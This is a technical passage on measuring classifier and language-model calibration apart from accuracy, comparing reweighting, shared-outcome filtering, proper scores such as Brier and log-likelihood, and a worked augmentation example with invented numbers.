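Yang and colleagues try to equalise accuracy without training new models. They developed their framework for language models, so applying it to image classifiers is a proposal. The models they tested answered questions from five sets and gave a confidence in each answer. They compared eight pairs of models or settings, such as a small and a large version of the same model. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the difference in accuracy correlated with the difference in ECE at −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81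 to −0.45). Many of these combinations reuse the same models and questions, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 40 independent comparisons would.

One method compares two models only on the questions that both got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy on those questions is the same. Across comparisons, the median share of questions kept was 78%, and the smallest was 55%.

Another keeps all the questions but changes how much each answer counts. Let *a*_A be the accuracy of the more accurate model and *a*_B that of the other. Each of the more accurate model's answers receives the weight

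$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

so that its weighted accuracy equals *a*_B. The evaluator then computes the ECE with these weights. If a few wrong answers receive very large weights, the result becomes less precise. In the median comparison, the weighted answers were as informative as about 90% of the original number, but in the worst case as only 14%.

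The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They answered 1,500 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, all answers | ECE, reweighted | ECE, shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 41.4% | 32.8 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| 72 billion | 71.7% | 20.6 | 40.0 | 27.6 |

The larger model looks better calibrated on the full set. Weighting each of its correct answers by 0.58 and each wrong one by 2.07 makes the smaller model look better by 7.2 points. On questions that both models get right or both get wrong, their calibration is almost equal.

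Such reversals occurred in 265 of 720 comparisons, counting a third method in which both models rate the same pool of answers. When Yang and colleagues drew new random samples of the questions, 122 of those reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points.

### How reweighting can penalise a calibrated model

Reweighting can create calibration error in a perfectly calibrated model, so a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. A classifier that is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. To compare it with a classifier that is 60% accurate, an evaluator gives each correct prediction a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong one 0.4/0.2 = 2. Out of 100 predictions, the 80 correct ones now count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. Weighted accuracy is 60% but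 confidence is still 80%, so the ECE is 20 points.

If the less accurate classifier is always 70% confident, its ECE is 10 points both before and after reweighting. Reweighting therefore makes it look better calibrated than a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy before reweighting.

For any perfectly calibrated model, the size of this penalty follows from the earlier formula for the confidence gap. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *t* the lower target accuracy. Reweighting lowers the accuracy at every confidence level between 0 and 100%, so every affected bin becomes overconfident, and

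$$\mathrm{ECE\ after\ reweighting} = (a-t)\,(1-m_1+m_0)$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the model's mean confidence on correct and wrong predictions. In the example both are 0.8, so the penalty is the full 20 points. A calibrated classifier that separates its right and wrong predictions better is penalised less. If it is 100% confident on 60% of images and 50% confident on the rest, its accuracy is also 80%, but *m*₁ is 0.875 and *m*₀ is 0.5. Its penalty is 0.2 × 0.625, or 12.5 points.

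This applies the accuracy-only prediction in reverse. Yang and colleagues assume that confidence on correct answers and confidence on wrong answers would each stay similar if accuracy changed. A classifier that stayed calibrated as its accuracy fell from 80% to 60% would violate that assumption, because its confidence would have to fall too.

A similar problem arises in forecasting, where selecting cases by their outcome can make a biased forecast look better than an ideal one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecast and one that was always 2.5 units too high. The ideal forecast had a lower mean absolute error over all cases (0.64 against 2.51), but a higher one among only the highest 5% of outcomes (1.35 against 1.16).

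They also explain why weighting a score by the outcome rewards dishonest probabilities. The report that gives the best expected score is no longer the true probability but the true probability multiplied by the weights and rescaled. For predictions that are right 80% of the time, the weights above make the best report

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.8}{0.75 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2} = 0.6$$

so a classifier would improve its reweighted Brier score by reporting 60% confidence instead of the correct 80%.

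Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an everyday example. If a shop has a day of very high sales, say 1,234 units of an item, the ideal forecast may have been lower, because such days include many on which chance pushed sales above what anyone could have expected. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast, not outcome, and comparing each group's average outcome with its forecast. The ordinary ECE already does this by binning predictions by confidence.

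Keeping only the images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong has the same weakness. Suppose one classifier is always 80% confident and is 80% accurate, the other is always 60% confident and is 60% accurate, and the first is right on every image that the second gets right. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set. They are both right on 60% of images and both wrong on 20%, so each is 75% accurate on the images kept, and their ECEs there are 5 and 15 points.

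Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and shared outcomes as a check. They treat agreement between the two methods as a sign that the conclusion is stable. In 79% of cases, the methods agreed on whether the ranking reversed. But both select or weight answers by outcome, so they could also agree because they share a bias.

The weights are safer for making the accuracy-only prediction. An evaluator can reweight the baseline's predictions to match the augmented model's accuracy, compute the ECE, and compare it with the augmented model's actual ECE. As before, this holds confidence fixed for correct and wrong predictions, but it doesn't require every bin to be overconfident. It also works for the RMS calibration error. The result is explicitly hypothetical, so it doesn't penalise the augmented model for being accurate.

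### Comparing accuracy at each level of confidence

Two classifiers can have different ECEs even if they are equally accurate at every confidence level. For example, both might be right 90% of the time when they are 90% confident, but only 60% of the time when they are 80% confident.

| Classifier | Share of predictions at 90% confidence | Share at 80% confidence | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
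| A | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 84% | 4 |

Classifier B is more accurate and has a lower ECE because it makes fewer predictions at the badly calibrated level. A user should trust a confidence of 80% equally little from either classifier. This is visible in a plot of accuracy against confidence but not in the ECE alone.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes the conditional kernel calibration error, which depends less on how often a model uses each confidence level. It estimates how outcomes vary with the predicted probabilities of all classes, then measures how far that relationship is from perfect calibration. In experiments on synthetic and real data, it ranked models more consistently than earlier measures did. It does not hold accuracy fixed, and a user who wants the average calibration error across actual predictions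 still needs the ECE.

### Changing confidence while accuracy stays constant

The most direct way to show that calibration can improve without a gain in accuracy is to change only a model's confidence. Temperature scaling does this exactly, and the gradient penalty added to NoisyMix did so approximately. Such an experiment rules out accuracy as the cause of better calibration, but it doesn't show that the new confidence is more useful, or that a method that also raises accuracy improves calibration in the same way.

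Chidambaram and Ge created their single-confidence version of the vision transformer to expose this weakness. Their technique, mean replacement recalibration, divides the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. The table adds the negative log-likelihood to the results given earlier.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Negative log-likelihood | All-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
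| Original | 85.14% | 9.42 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement is the best version by accuracy and ECE, but its probabilities score much worse in the other two columns. Those two columns are proper scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For example, if a prediction has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25.

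Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting a proper score alongside accuracy and calibration error. They note that several influential papers relied only on accuracy and ECE or similar measures, including those by Thulasidasan and colleagues on Mixup and by Wen and colleagues on combining augmentation with ensembles. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. But accuracy and ECE can't show whether a training method that lowered confidence also made it less informative.

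A proper score is easiest to interpret when accuracy is constant. If the ECE and the Brier score both fall, the probabilities have improved overall. If the ECE falls but the Brier score rises, as with mean replacement, the model has lost useful information. When accuracy changes, a better Brier score may come mostly from refinement, so an evaluation should report the score's calibration part separately. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the ECE, which uses absolute differences, is not the calibration part of any score in the broad class they study.

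Calibration estimates also need a correction for the bias from small bins, especially when the errors being compared are only a few points.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new augmentation method improves calibration on noisy images. It trains a baseline, an augmented network of the same size, and a wider network without the augmentation. The numbers in this example are invented, and each ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

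| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Noisy accuracy | Noisy confidence | Noisy ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 98% | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| Augmented | 95% | 92% | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| Wider | 96% | 98% | 80% | 91% | 11 |
| Baseline, after temperature scaling | 95% | 95% | 70% | 84% | 14 |
| Augmented, after temperature scaling | 95% | 95% | 80% | 86% | 6 |
| Wider, after temperature scaling | 96% | 96% | 80% | 87% | 7 |

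Before scaling, augmentation lowers the ECE on noisy images from 20 points to 2. If the baseline's mean confidence had stayed at 90%, the 10-point accuracy gain would have lowered the ECE to 10 points. The baseline's confidence averages 96% when it is right and 76% when it is wrong. If those two averages had stayed fixed instead, mean confidence would have risen to 92% at 80% accuracy, for an ECE of 12 points. Accuracy therefore accounts for 8 to 10 points of the 18-point drop, and lower confidence accounts for the rest.

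On clean images, the baseline and the augmented network both have an ECE of 3 points, but the baseline is overconfident and the augmented network is underconfident. This suggests that the augmented network's lower confidence is not specific to noisy images. The laboratory removes this difference by fitting a temperature for each network on clean images. The ECE on noisy images is then 14 points for the baseline and 6 for the augmented network, so the calibration gain shrinks from 18 points to 8.

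Accuracy alone can explain the remaining 8 points. After scaling, the baseline's confidence on noisy images averages 90% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. At 80% accuracy, those averages give a mean confidence of 86% and an ECE of 6 points, the same as the augmented network's ECE. The laboratory also finds that the augmented network's own averages are 90% and 70%, so the match is not due to errors that cancel out.

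The wider network is as accurate as the augmented one, so comparing them holds accuracy fixed. The augmented network's ECE is 9 points lower before scaling, but the difference is only 1 point after scaling. That difference is small enough that the laboratory should train each network several times before drawing a conclusion from it.

If the wider network's ECE had been 12 points after scaling, the augmentation would have had a clear advantage over widening the network. Accuracy would still explain the augmented network's improvement over the baseline. The wider network would have done worse because widening had also raised its confidence, which cancelled most of the benefit of its higher accuracy.
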